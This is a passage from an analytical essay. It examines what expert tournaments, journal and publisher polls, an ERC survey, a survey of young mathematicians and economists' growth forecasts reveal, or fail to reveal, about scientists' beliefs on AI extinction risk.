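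Anyone with the right software can calculate the missing medians from *xpt-lib*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public package of data and code, which contains the anonymous forecasts and each expert's specialty or specialties. They would have to decide how to treat experts with more than one specialty and allow for small flaws in the data. The tournament's software sometimes recorded submission times wrongly, so a handful of valid forecasts dropped out of the analysis. In a group of about a dozen people, one or two missing answers could noticeably move the median.

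Even without that calculation, the published totals put some limits on what the other experts could have said. Of the 163 people who answered the AI question for 2100, 88 were superforecasters and 29 were AI experts, which leaves 46 other experts. Fifteen of these were general existential-risk experts, so only about 31 came from nuclear, biological and climate research combined.

At least five of the 46 experts outside AI must have answered 1% or more. By Grilo's figures, the median answer across the whole tournament, leaving out zeros, was 1%, so at least 78 people answered 1% or more. At most 44 of them were superforecasters, because half of the 88 superforecasters answered 0.38% or less, and at most 29 were AI experts.

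This minimum is not very informative, because it allows for the unlikely case in which every AI expert and every superforecaster above the superforecasters' median answered 1% or more. If instead a third of superforecasters and four-fifths of AI experts answered 1% or more, then about 25 of the other 46 experts must have too, and the median for those 46 would be at least 1%. These fractions are guesses, and the general existential-risk experts could be raising the result. But the answers would have to follow a fairly odd pattern for the other experts to have been as sceptical as the superforecasters.

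The experts' forecasts of extinction from any cause also set a loose upper limit on their forecasts for AI. The median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6%, and a consistent forecaster can't give extinction from AI a higher chance than extinction from any cause. At least half of the experts, counting all fields together, should therefore have put the chance of extinction from AI at 6% or less.

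The correlations between participants' answers are also weak evidence that outside experts were more worried about AI than superforecasters were. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks too. Nuclear experts gave nuclear extinction a much higher probability than superforecasters did, so they might have been more worried about AI as well. But the pattern holds on average across all participants, and nuclear experts could easily be an exception, since they had a professional reason to rate nuclear risk in particular highly.

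Even an exact median of each field's answers would be an imprecise estimate of that field's view. If the tournament's 14 nuclear experts were a random sample of all nuclear specialists, a 94% confidence interval for the median specialist's view would run from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest. When opinions vary by a factor of a hundred or more, those two answers could easily differ by a factor of ten. An interval from 0.3% to 3%, for example, would include values close to both the superforecasters' median and the AI experts'.

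The 14 were not a random sample, and neither were the 14 specialists in biological threats, few of whom were laboratory biologists. Six worked on health security, two on technology policy, two on forecasting infectious disease and two on computational biology. The other two were a synthetic biologist and a bioengineer. Eight of these specialists were graduate students, and only one was a professor. They may have been well suited to a tournament about global catastrophes, but they can't represent biology as a whole, because most biologists study neither epidemics nor weapons.

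The tournament's funders worried that discussing engineered diseases might spread dangerous ideas, so the main tournament had no question about extinction from pathogens. Biological specialists therefore gave extinction forecasts only about other people's fields during the tournament. They were asked for probabilities in their own field in a short survey afterwards.

The study also leaves out most of science. It covered AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear weapons, and had no separate groups of economists, chemists or physicists. Many of its experts were interested in existential risk before they applied, so their views are a useful check on those of AI experts but a poor guide to what ordinary scientists believe.

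### Forecasts that assume general AI

After the tournament, the Institute asked participants how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. It defined artificial general intelligence as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. In a second set of questions, it asked them to assume that world output would, in some year by 2070, exceed its previous annual record by more than 15%. It called this scenario transformative AI. These are the median answers from the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts who responded.

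| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, with no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given general AI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given general AI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The figures in the first row are lower than the tournament's main results because they cover only people who also completed the later survey. The AI experts who completed that survey were, on the whole, less worried than the full group of 29.

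Assuming that general AI arrives by 2070 appears to raise superforecasters' median risk estimate more than fourfold and AI experts' threefold. The gap between the groups also narrows. The AI experts' median is about nine times the superforecasters' with no condition, six times if general AI arrives by 2070, and little more than twice if the deadline for harm is also extended to 2200. This would suggest that much of the disagreement is about when powerful AI will arrive and how soon it could do harm, rather than whether it could ever be dangerous.

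The comparison has a serious flaw, however. The unconditional question asked about extinction caused by AI, while the conditional question, as the Institute worded it, asked for "the probability of human extinction" without naming a cause. In the main tournament, the median superforecaster had already given a 1% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, the same as the conditional answer. The median for experts in all fields was 6%, which matches the AI experts' conditional answer. Participants who took the conditional question literally may have included nuclear war and other dangers in their estimates, with general AI making little or no difference. Others probably assumed the question meant extinction by AI. The medians cannot show how many people read it each way.

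There is another reason to treat the conditional forecasts with caution. If the 1% referred only to AI, superforecasters could have given general AI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070, because anything higher would push their overall estimate above 0.225%. For the AI experts, the maximum would be about 33%. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in the main tournament, superforecasters' median date for an "advanced" AI system was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. That system had to meet a list of technical capabilities, which may be an easier test than replacing all human labour, and medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly. Even so, one would expect this mismatch if many people had included other causes of extinction in their conditional answers.

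The tournament's published figures cover only AI experts and superforecasters, so we can't tell from them how nuclear, biological or climate specialists would respond to the arrival of general AI. Those specialists might have given low risk estimates in 2022 because they thought general AI was far away or because they thought it would be manageable, and these two views would call for very different responses now.

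### A forecast from before ChatGPT

The tournament stopped accepting forecasts on 31 October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so participants were judging a technology that most people had never used. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups underestimated how quickly it would improve. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed, and domain experts gave 9%.

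Faster progress would not necessarily have raised everyone's estimate of the danger. Someone who expected powerful AI in 2060 and now expects it in 2030 sees more years of possible harm before 2100, but may also have been reassured by using today's systems. Experts outside AI had more to learn from the years after the tournament than AI experts, many of whom had already worked with large language models. Even if someone now extracted the outside experts' 2022 answers from the data, they would mostly show what those experts thought of AI before they had much direct experience of it.

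## Polls of working scientists by journals, publishers and funders

Journals, publishers and research funders have polled many more scientists about AI than the 80 experts who took part in the 2022 tournament. Some of their samples include several thousand people from every field. The organisers mostly wanted to know how scientists use AI at work and whether it is good for research. None of the main polls estimated how likely scientists think a catastrophe is, although two smaller surveys, one of European grant-holders and one of young mathematicians, touched on the subject.

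### What *Nature* asked

In 2023, the journal *Nature* surveyed more than 1,600 researchers around the world about AI tools in research. More than half expected such tools to become "very important" or "essential" in their fields within a decade (Library Learning Space, 2023). Three years later, *Nature* listed the respondents' concerns as misinformation, biased data and rising unemployment, all serious problems but far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity. Even a question about catastrophe would not have isolated the views of scientists outside the field, because nearly half of the sample said that their research involved studying or developing AI.

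*Nature* shared its 2026 poll on its website, on social media and in its email newsletter, so respondents were self-selected. The 1,907 respondents came from 75 countries, with 38% in the United States. According to the journal, the questions covered how respondents felt about AI, whether it was good or bad for science, and how often they used it. Twenty-three per cent thought AI tools were having a positive effect on research, 31% thought the effect was negative, and nearly half thought it depended on how people used them. These answers don't show whether respondents expect a catastrophe, because a scientist could believe AI will wipe out humanity in 2060 and still think its effect on research today is positive.

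In *Nature*'s poll, 63% of respondents said that the risks of using tools such as large language models to analyse data and scientific literature outweigh the benefits. The obvious risk there is a wrong result. O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers about AI in general, and only 9% said that the risks outweigh the benefits. Because the questions differ, the two figures don't show that outside scientists are seven times as likely to be alarmed.

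Scientists' feelings about AI also did not reliably predict their other answers. About 48% felt negative towards AI, but only 34% never used it in their research, so at least 14% must have used AI while feeling negative about it, and the true share is probably higher. Similarly, at least 15% thought the risks of using AI on data and literature outweighed the benefits but did not feel negative about AI overall.

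In 2025, *Nature* polled 5,000 researchers, but only about using AI to write papers. According to Library Learning Space (2025), they generally accepted the use of chatbots to help prepare manuscripts, though relatively few reported doing it, and those who did often had not disclosed it. *Nature* considered the results of its 2026 poll similar to those from 2023, but the similarity was in opinions about research tools. Scientists' beliefs about catastrophe could have changed a great deal in those three years without affecting the results of any of these polls.

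### Surveys by publishers and AI companies

The scientific publisher Wiley surveyed nearly 5,000 researchers in more than 70 countries. More than half considered AI more efficient for certain tasks, but only 45% of the first 1,043 respondents used AI tools in their research, according to The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI, but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds*. Researchers in China and Germany, particularly computer scientists, were the most open to AI. These results are about adoption, but a single question on extinction in a survey this large could have produced separate medians for physicists, chemists and biologists, which the 2022 tournament was far too small to provide.

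The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,999 researchers and clinicians in 123 countries between December 2023 and February 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *Generative AI is already firmly anchored in science, according to survey*. Times Higher Education's *One in three researchers now using ChatGPT at work* (2024) reports that 41% of the more than 2,200 researchers felt positive about AI, 48% had mixed feelings, 10% were unsure and 1% felt negative.

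The share of scientists who disliked AI was 1% in this Elsevier survey and 48% in *Nature*'s 2026 poll. Some of the change may be real, but a rise that large is hard to believe, and the two polls also had different samples and answer options. Someone with several objections to AI and one good use for it could report mixed feelings to Elsevier, but *Nature*'s middle option was "neutral", which describes such a person much less well. Since poll results on scientists' general attitude to AI can differ this much, they are no basis for guessing what scientists believe about extinction.

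Other surveys have narrower subjects. IOP Publishing's *AI and peer review 2025* (2025) found that 41% of respondents expected generative AI to have a positive impact on peer review, up from 29% a year earlier, but the publisher warns that the later sample was much smaller and came from a different population. SciPinion, which has polled scientists every year since 2023, asks about AI's role in their fields, its reliability and its effect on the quality of research (*AI in Scientific Practice*, 2026). *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sociologists, also covers AI as a research tool.

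AI companies have begun to survey scientists too, and their results are the most favourable. In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of respondents, all already ChatGPT users, expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. In Google's *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI but also a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Anthropic's survey of 1,260 social scientists found that more than 80% had tried chatbots in their research and 20% had adopted coding agents, according to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026).

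The organisers probably asked about what they needed to know. Publishers have to write rules for authors and reviewers, and AI companies want to learn which products researchers will use, so questions about extinction would be of little use to either.

### Why missing answers are not evidence

The polls by *Nature*, Wiley and Elsevier provide almost no evidence about how many scientists think AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. None of the reported answers depends much on that belief, so the results would have been almost the same whether 40% of the world's scientists held it or only 1% (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

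If a pollster leaves extinction off a list of concerns, the results don't measure whether scientists worry about it. A journalist who reads that scientists worry most about misinformation, bias and unemployment could still easily conclude that they don't worry about extinction, because a ranking of concerns looks complete.

Adding extinction to the list would be of limited help if respondents could choose only their top three worries. A low ranking would show that extinction was not a priority for most of them, but not that they thought it improbable.

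Open questions avoid the problem of a fixed list, but people seldom write down everything they believe. Among AI researchers, the share who gave extinction or something comparably bad at least a 10% chance in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was more than ten times the share of answers that named existential risk in the University College London survey. If 3% of scientists in other fields volunteered a fear of extinction, the share who rated its chance at 10% or higher could be only that 3%, or more than a third if they respond to surveys as AI researchers do.

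### The European Research Council's question about misuse

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research in every discipline, came closest to asking about a catastrophe. It surveyed grant-holders whose projects involved AI and published the results and full questionnaire in *Use and impact of Artificial Intelligence in the scientific process* (2023).

The organisers searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of 14,829 projects for terms related to AI. After further checks they settled on 1,046 projects, led by 1,034 researchers who were developing AI, using it or studying its effects. Of these researchers, 300 completed the survey between 16 October and 12 November 2023, a response rate of 29%. The sample is therefore better defined than *Nature*'s, but it represents only the roughly 7% of ERC projects that had something to do with AI. Half of the respondents worked in the physical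 sciences and engineering, which in the ERC's classification includes computer science, so some were AI researchers.

Respondents rated how likely it was that the use of AI in science would have each of ten bad effects by 2030.

| Effect by 2030 | "Likely" or "highly likely" |
|---|---|
| Intrusive and discriminatory uses, such as mass surveillance | 79% |
| Lack of transparency and replicability | 71% |
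| More bias in data or models | 71% |
| Inequality between researchers and organisations | 68% |
| Reliance on correlations instead of deterministic models | 66% |
| Greater risk of misuse, such as "bio hazard" or lethal drugs | 64% |
| Concentration of AI development outside the EU | 63% |
| Less diverse AI research because large companies dominate | 61% |
| Shortage of AI skills and specialists | 55% |
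| Outsourcing of scientific jobs to AI | 33% |

The 64% for misuse does not establish that respondents widely feared mass death, although an engineered pandemic is among the best-known ways AI might contribute to it. The ERC asked whether AI would *increase* the risk, not how large the risk was. A respondent who expected the yearly chance of a deadly engineered outbreak to rise from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000 could answer "highly likely", and so could someone who expected it to reach one in ten. The examples also include lethal drugs, which could kill a few people or a great many.

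The ERC calls the effects at the top of the list the most worrying, but respondents rated only how likely each effect was. Misuse's sixth place therefore does not mean that they feared five other effects more. A biologist might consider biased data almost certain and biological attacks unlikely, yet worry far more about the attacks. Misuse also had one of the highest shares of "don't know" answers, at 16%.

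Seventy-two per cent of respondents in the social sciences and humanities thought AI would increase the risk of misuse, compared with 60% in the life sciences and 60% in the physical sciences and engineering. It is a little surprising that life scientists did not stand out, since they know most about biological hazards. But there were only about 54 of them, which gives a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points even if they were a random sample, so life scientists as a whole could well be as worried as social scientists.

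The ERC also asked respondents to choose up to three risks of generative AI in science from a list of eight. The most popular choices were false or inaccurate information (62%), damage to research integrity (50%) and overreliance on AI (46%). The list had no option for deaths, weapons or loss of human control. Respondents could write in another risk under "Other", but only 1% (about three people) did. The write-in box therefore did little to make up for the missing options, especially since the question covered only science and the years before 2030.

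One respondent, Giulio Ruffini of the company Neuroelectrics, looked further ahead. Asked about the main uses of AI in science by 2030, he described AI first amplifying human abilities and then taking over science in collaboration with people. Later, humans "may be too primitive to be relevant to research", and AIs eventually become "a new species". This sounds close to a permanent loss of human control, although the published passage doesn't mention harm to anyone. The ERC didn't ask respondents whether they had thought about such a future or how likely they found it.

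The survey is also more than three years old. In 2023, 76% of respondents thought AI was unlikely to carry out the whole scientific process by itself by 2030, and 59% thought it unlikely to take over scientific jobs and badly damage researchers' careers. By September 2026, AI had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and many young mathematicians had begun to doubt they had a future in research.

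### What young mathematicians wrote about extinction

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) contains answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdoctoral researchers. Most worked in pure mathematics, but the sample included applied mathematicians, statisticians and theoretical computer scientists. The three organisers, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked colleagues elsewhere to circulate an online form, which also spread by word of mouth and through group chats. The form was open from 17 September to 8 October 2026.

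Press coverage has focused on careers. Almost 70% of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, and 81% had at least considered changing their plans because of AI, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026). The Chinese article *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (DeepTech, 2026) reported that nearly 70% worried that research funding would move to private AI laboratories.

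The survey also let respondents tick any number of issues that worried them "significantly", including AI's broader implications beyond mathematics. Brandenberger and colleagues note that this was among the worries most widely shared by people with different opinions of AI in mathematics, along with the strain on reviewers and unequal access to computing power. But respondents could have ticked it because they were worried about extinction, mass unemployment or fake news, so we can't tell from the number of ticks how many feared a catastrophe.

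The organisers also asked how much respondents considered ethical issues outside mathematics when using AI for research, and gave misinformation and military contracts as examples. One person replied, "I hadn't even thought to think about these things until reading this question." Besides omitting some concerns, a survey can evidently prompt others that respondents had not considered.

The written comments are more informative. Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of them, around 120, chosen at random. Six of these mention human extinction or existential risk, and a seventh compares worried mathematicians to a dinosaur wondering whether an approaching meteor's shadow will spoil its trip to the beach.

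In three of the seven comments, respondents considered human survival so important that worries about mathematics seemed minor. One of them believed that many "informed and thoughtful people" expect everyone to die within a few years, and felt odd ticking any box on the list of worries except the last. Another respondent was considering a move into AI safety, but would make it only if they became worried enough about existential risk and thought they could help. Someone else listed extinction among their concerns and then returned to the subject of the job market.

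If the unpublished comments are similar, about 14 comments in the whole survey raised the subject, from at most about 5% of respondents. The share of young mathematicians who expect a catastrophe could be different, because commenting was optional and most of the questions were about mathematics. The comments also weren't entirely spontaneous. Three of the seven were replies to an invitation to expand on the list of worries, and the option about implications beyond mathematics may have brought extinction to mind.

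Brandenberger and colleagues also caution that this was not a rigorous scientific survey and that their own opinions may have influenced the questions and which groups they contacted. Almost everyone responded before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems. Still, the comments are direct evidence that some young scientists outside machine learning take extinction seriously enough to raise it in a survey about their profession.

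### The worries that the polls do measure

The polls are much better evidence of what worries scientists about AI in their daily work than of what they believe about catastrophic risk. Errors are a common complaint. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Brisbane who studies clinical prediction models, told *Nature* that a language model had made it feasible to extract data from many articles, but that it made mistakes and the quality of the work had not improved. Irene Kaplow, a computational biologist, knew of colleagues who used a genetics model on other species, although its developers had trained it only on human and mouse data.

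Half of the ERC's respondents chose damage to research integrity, including plagiarism, among their main concerns about generative AI, and 71% thought AI was likely to increase bias in data or models. Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of Generative AI by Academic Biomedical Researchers* reports that the usual criticisms in biomedicine are that AI's output isn't good enough for specialised research, that AI harms society or the environment, and that it threatens research integrity.

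Pressure to adopt AI is the other recurring theme. Nearly 60% of *Nature*'s respondents in 2026 felt they would be left behind if they did not use AI tools. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that 55% of the mathematicians who gave an opinion disliked using AI for research and 31% liked it. Even so, 62% of the 181 people who answered a question about subscriptions paid for AI at least partly out of their own pockets. One respondent wrote that they would prefer never to use AI in mathematics but felt they had to keep up with colleagues who did.

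This pressure is somewhat relevant to catastrophic risk, because one common argument is that competition will push companies and governments to deploy AI systems they don't trust. Scientists who have felt such pressure may find that argument more convincing. But reluctantly buying a chatbot subscription is very different from expecting a disaster, and the polls don't show whether these scientists are more convinced.

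Worry about errors is even harder to interpret. A scientist who thinks AI is unreliable might fear the consequences when hospitals and armies depend on it, or might conclude that it will never be capable enough to threaten humanity. One mathematician called AI "deeply incompetent at original research" and doubted that it was useful at all. Another was more productive with AI, but expected it to surpass them soon, even at choosing and framing problems, and had become "much more pessimistic about the future". Only the second seems to expect the kind of powerful AI that most predictions of extinction assume.

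## Economists' forecasts about powerful AI

Economists have given more detailed forecasts about AI than any other group of scientists outside machine learning. Some of these forecasts assume that AI will outperform people at most kinds of work within a few years. But nearly all the forecasts are about growth, jobs and inequality, so they provide much less evidence about catastrophe than they seem to.

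For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts were 27 employees of AI companies and 25 think-tank researchers who work on AI policy, so they are not directly comparable to the published AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

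### Which economists took part

The team looked for economists who write about AI, economists who study growth and technological change, and famous economists such as Nobel laureates. It searched RePEc (a database of economics papers), the speaker lists of conferences on AI and the economy, and the staff lists of the top 100 economics institutions. To qualify, nearly everyone needed a doctorate, a job as an economist, and either 300 citations or a post at one of those institutions. Economists employed by AI companies could qualify.

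Ninety economists completed the survey, and the team removed 21 who did not meet its criteria. Of the remaining 69, 43 worked on growth and technology, 24 worked on AI and two were famous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, calls them "leading economists". That description is generous, because about 63% had never published in any of the five most prestigious economics journals. Eminent economists may have been unwilling to take a survey that lasted eight hours on average, even at $100 an hour. Signing a statement takes less time, and 16 Nobel laureates were among the more than 200 economists who signed one on AI called *We Must Act Now*, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy*.

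Still, most of the 69 specialise in how new technology changes economies, the expertise these questions called for. They also gave the questions far more thought than a typical poll allows. The economists' results below are reweighted to better match the experience and location of those invited, and are medians unless stated otherwise.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

Respondents read descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

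In the *slow* scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, but it rarely finds new solutions to hard problems.

In the *moderate* scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days, run laboratories with human assistants, and drive a taxi anywhere a person could.

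In the *rapid* scenario, AI can match or surpass the best human workers. It does years of research in months or days, programs better than any human freelancer, and manages companies as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots can do chores in any home in the world.

A capability counted only if AI could do the task reliably and for no more than a human professional would cost. It did not have to be in use, so an economist could expect rapid progress in AI capabilities but little change in the average office.

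On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance of best matching 2030, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their combined 61% for moderate or rapid progress was almost the same as the AI experts' 62%. This is a little surprising, since one might expect economists to doubt the technology more than people who build it or write policy for it.

Some of the agreement may come from the survey itself. Before giving their own probabilities, both economists and AI experts saw an earlier expert panel's forecast of about 30% for slow progress, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. Both groups' averages for moderate progress were within two percentage points of the panel's. They may have agreed anyway, but an economist with no firm opinion about robots could easily have started from the panel's figures.

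Economists may also have changed their minds since the main study. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts it surveys repeatedly. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the median in the main study. Karger and colleagues note that LEAP has different members, so they can't attribute the whole difference to recent progress in AI.

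### The growth forecasts

Survey respondents forecast annual growth, after inflation, in America's gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what its economy produces. The table shows the median forecasts for the five years to the start of 2030 and the five years to the start of 2050.

| Group | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2030 if AI progress is rapid | Growth to 2050 | Growth to 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
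|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists expected American growth to continue at almost the same rate as in the previous five years, when it averaged 2.4% a year. This was more optimistic than most official and private forecasts for the period to 2030, which were around 2%.

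Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expected annual growth of 3.5%, far below the 30% that some researchers have discussed as a possible result of advanced AI. Growth of 3.5% would be high for a rich country, but the United States sustained it for a decade as recently as 1992–2001. In the same scenario, the economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for roughly half of the fall. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth by then, a share last reached in 1939.

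The economists seem to believe that machines could become better than people at most work without transforming the growth rate. Doubt about the technology can't explain their modest overall forecast of 2.5% growth a year to 2030, because an economist who was certain of rapid progress but otherwise agreed with the median would add only 0.8 percentage points. The overall forecast also matches the average of their growth forecasts for each scenario, weighted by the probabilities they gave.

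### Why they expect such small effects

The most common explanation was that new technology takes a long time to spread. One economist wrote that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. The economist expected AI to spread faster, but thought companies would still need time to reorganise and deal with regulation. Others pointed out that cars and personal computers were around for decades before they made a measurable difference to productivity.

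Economists expected other forces to hold growth back, including an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change. Some thought shortages of electricity and chips would limit the use of AI, however good it became, because power plants and data centres take years to build. Several doubted that any developed economy could sustain growth above 10%, since none ever has.

These are sensible reasons to expect a delay, but they are less convincing for 2050. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses human workers by 2030, which leaves 20 years for companies to reorganise and builders to put up power plants. One respondent argued that by the late 2040s AI might already have spread through the economy and growth might have slowed again. This is possible, but it would require a large burst of growth earlier.

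Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have kept their forecasts too close to past growth because the survey showed a graph of historical growth beside the question. The graph could have affected every group, though, and AI experts who saw it still gave higher forecasts for 2050.

Some economists lowered their growth forecasts for a different reason. They thought rapid AI progress might lead to war, social collapse or an existential catastrophe, any of which would reduce GDP. Their modest forecasts therefore partly reflected a belief that AI is dangerous.

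### Where the groups differ

AI experts' and economists' growth forecasts differ most for 2050 under rapid AI progress, with AI experts expecting 5.3% a year and economists 3.5%. An economy growing at 5.3% doubles in about 13 years, compared with 20 years at 3.5%. The most optimistic quarter of AI experts expected growth of at least 10%, compared with at least 4.5% for the most optimistic quarter of economists.

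With such small groups, the gap could be partly due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the median runs from 3.0% to 4.0% for economists and from 3.5% to 7.0% for AI experts. But a similar gap appeared in LEAP, where the median was 4.0% among 54 economists and 6.0% among 126 AI experts, so it probably isn't just chance.

AI experts were also more pessimistic about work. If AI progress was rapid, they expected 8% unemployment in 2050, compared with the economists' 6%, and a smaller share of national income for workers. The biggest disagreement was about policy and had little to do with AI expertise. A government job guarantee was supported by 57% of the public but only 14% of economists.

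However, most of the disagreement was within groups. Karger and colleagues broke down the total variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030, which included both each person's uncertainty and the differences between people. About 79% came from individuals' own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, 16% from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to growth, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario was likely. These economists seem to disagree mainly about how AI would affect growth, whereas Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI and growth mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve.

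That conclusion is more secure for 2030 than for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030. Two economists could both expect slow progress until then, while one expects superhuman AI in 2040 and the other expects it never to arrive. The analysis would count the difference in their 2050 forecasts as disagreement about AI's economic effects, even though they disagree about the technology. At least one economist did expect a substantial chance of an AI "takeoff" between 2030 and 2050, whichever scenario came true by 2030.

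### No question about catastrophe

The questionnaire has no question about how likely a catastrophe is. It covers growth, employment, wealth, household income, life satisfaction, AI's use of electricity and six economic policies. One question is whether a panel of experts in 2030 will agree that AI systems generally do what people ask and avoid "obvious harms", but this is about everyday reliability. Respondents also choose between three descriptions of AI's effect on society by 2050, which range from a useful tool to a change at least as great as the Industrial Revolution. None of them describes a disaster.

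Extinction comes up only in the instructions for unusual answers. Respondents who thought "human economic activity" would cease, for example, were to enter growth of −100%. For each period, respondents gave a median growth forecast, a high figure that they thought growth had a 10% chance of exceeding, and a low figure that they thought it had a 10% chance of falling below. An economist who saw a 9% chance of extinction by 2050 would therefore have had no reason to enter −100% anywhere.

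The low figures set a rough upper limit on the risk the economists saw. For the five years to 2050, three-quarters of them gave a low figure of −0.5% or higher. If they followed the instructions, they put the chance that human economic activity would have ended by then at no more than 10%. This is not very reassuring, since 10% is twice the median that AI researchers gave for extinction or something comparably bad in the AI Impacts survey. The same limit applies to most of the AI experts and superforecasters, since at least three-quarters of them gave low figures of −0.1% or higher.

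The written explanations show that a growth forecast may not reveal a forecaster's view of catastrophic risk. One economist expected growth of 3.5% a year to 2030, well above the median, but also saw "at least a 10% risk of a catastrophic outcome" by 2050. This economist gave a low figure of −100% and a high figure of 20%. The 20% represented "material utopia for all". A superforecaster who expected growth of 3.8% to 2030 put the chance of extinction at 40% if artificial general intelligence is developed, and thought its development by 2050 more likely than not. Together, these figures imply a chance of extinction above 20%.

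Even a count of the −100% answers would miss some worried people. Another economist feared that humanity could lose control of AI and that most of civilisation might be destroyed, but wrote that this would reduce growth "to 0". We also can't use the published explanations to estimate how common such fears are, because an AI tool selected those explanations for the quality of their arguments.

A catastrophe that humanity survived would be harder still to detect in the forecasts. Suppose a tenth of Americans died between 2045 and 2050, and this made GDP in 2050 a tenth lower than it would have been with growth of 2.5% a year. The economy would still have grown by about 0.4% a year, which equals the median economist's low figure for that period. If the same disaster struck in 2035, it might not lower the forecast for 2045–2050, and growth could even be unusually fast while the country rebuilt.

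The Clark Center regularly polls panels of prominent economists in the United States and Europe. In *AI and Growth*, it asked both panels whether AI would substantially raise growth in income per person over the next ten years, and they gave similar answers. It also asked them whether AI would substantially raise unemployment. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied to the growth question that there was "huge uncertainty" and that applications capable of producing large gains did not exist yet. In *AI and Productivity Growth*, an American poll, the center asked about growth over a longer period and whether AI would matter more for it than the internet had.

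None of these four questions is about catastrophe, and income per person is an especially poor indicator of one. English wages rose after the Black Death because fewer workers were left. So an economist could agree that AI will make the average person much richer and still expect it to kill a great many people.

### How growth and risk might be connected

An economist's estimate of the risk from AI should depend on how capable they expect AI to become and how dangerous they think it would be at that level. Karger and colleagues measured only the first. Economists put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 14% and AI experts put it at 16%, a difference too small to produce a large gap in risk estimates. So if economists turn out to be much less worried than AI experts about the next few years, it is probably because they think highly capable AI would be safer or easier to control.

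Economists' arguments about growth might lead them to discount some kinds of catastrophe. Slow adoption should delay any disaster that requires companies, armies and governments to hand over important decisions to AI first. Shortages of chips and electricity could also slow down AI systems that were improving themselves. But a terrorist who used AI to design a virus would need only one capable system, so even economists who are right about slow adoption have little reason to dismiss the risk of misuse.

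Karger and colleagues found that respondents who forecast lower growth tended to mention the extreme dangers of rapid progress less often in their explanations. Perhaps they thought AI would be too weak or too slow to do much good or harm. This is only weak evidence that they thought less about disaster, because people who didn't mention a danger when explaining a GDP forecast may still have believed in it.

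Similarly, in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to both explosive economic growth and extinction from AI. AI experts put the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100 at 25%, while superforecasters put it at between 2% and 3%. The AI experts' estimate was about ten times as high for growth and about eight times as high for extinction. One explanation is that they expected more powerful technology, which would make both outcomes more likely.

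The later survey gives some idea of how economists would have answered the tournament's growth question. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist saw only a 10% chance that American growth would average more than 7% a year between 2045 and 2050. This seems closer to the superforecasters' view in 2022 than to the AI experts', although the tournament asked about a single year of extraordinary world growth by 2100, not average American growth over five years. The economists' views on extinction could be close to either group's.

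## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 2026 questions on catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the members of LEAP, who include economists, how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity. The question was part of the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. This appears to be the most recent survey to collect such probabilities from a group that includes scientists outside machine learning. But the Institute's summary pools the economists' answers with those of computer scientists, AI company employees and policy researchers, so we can't tell from it what the economists think.

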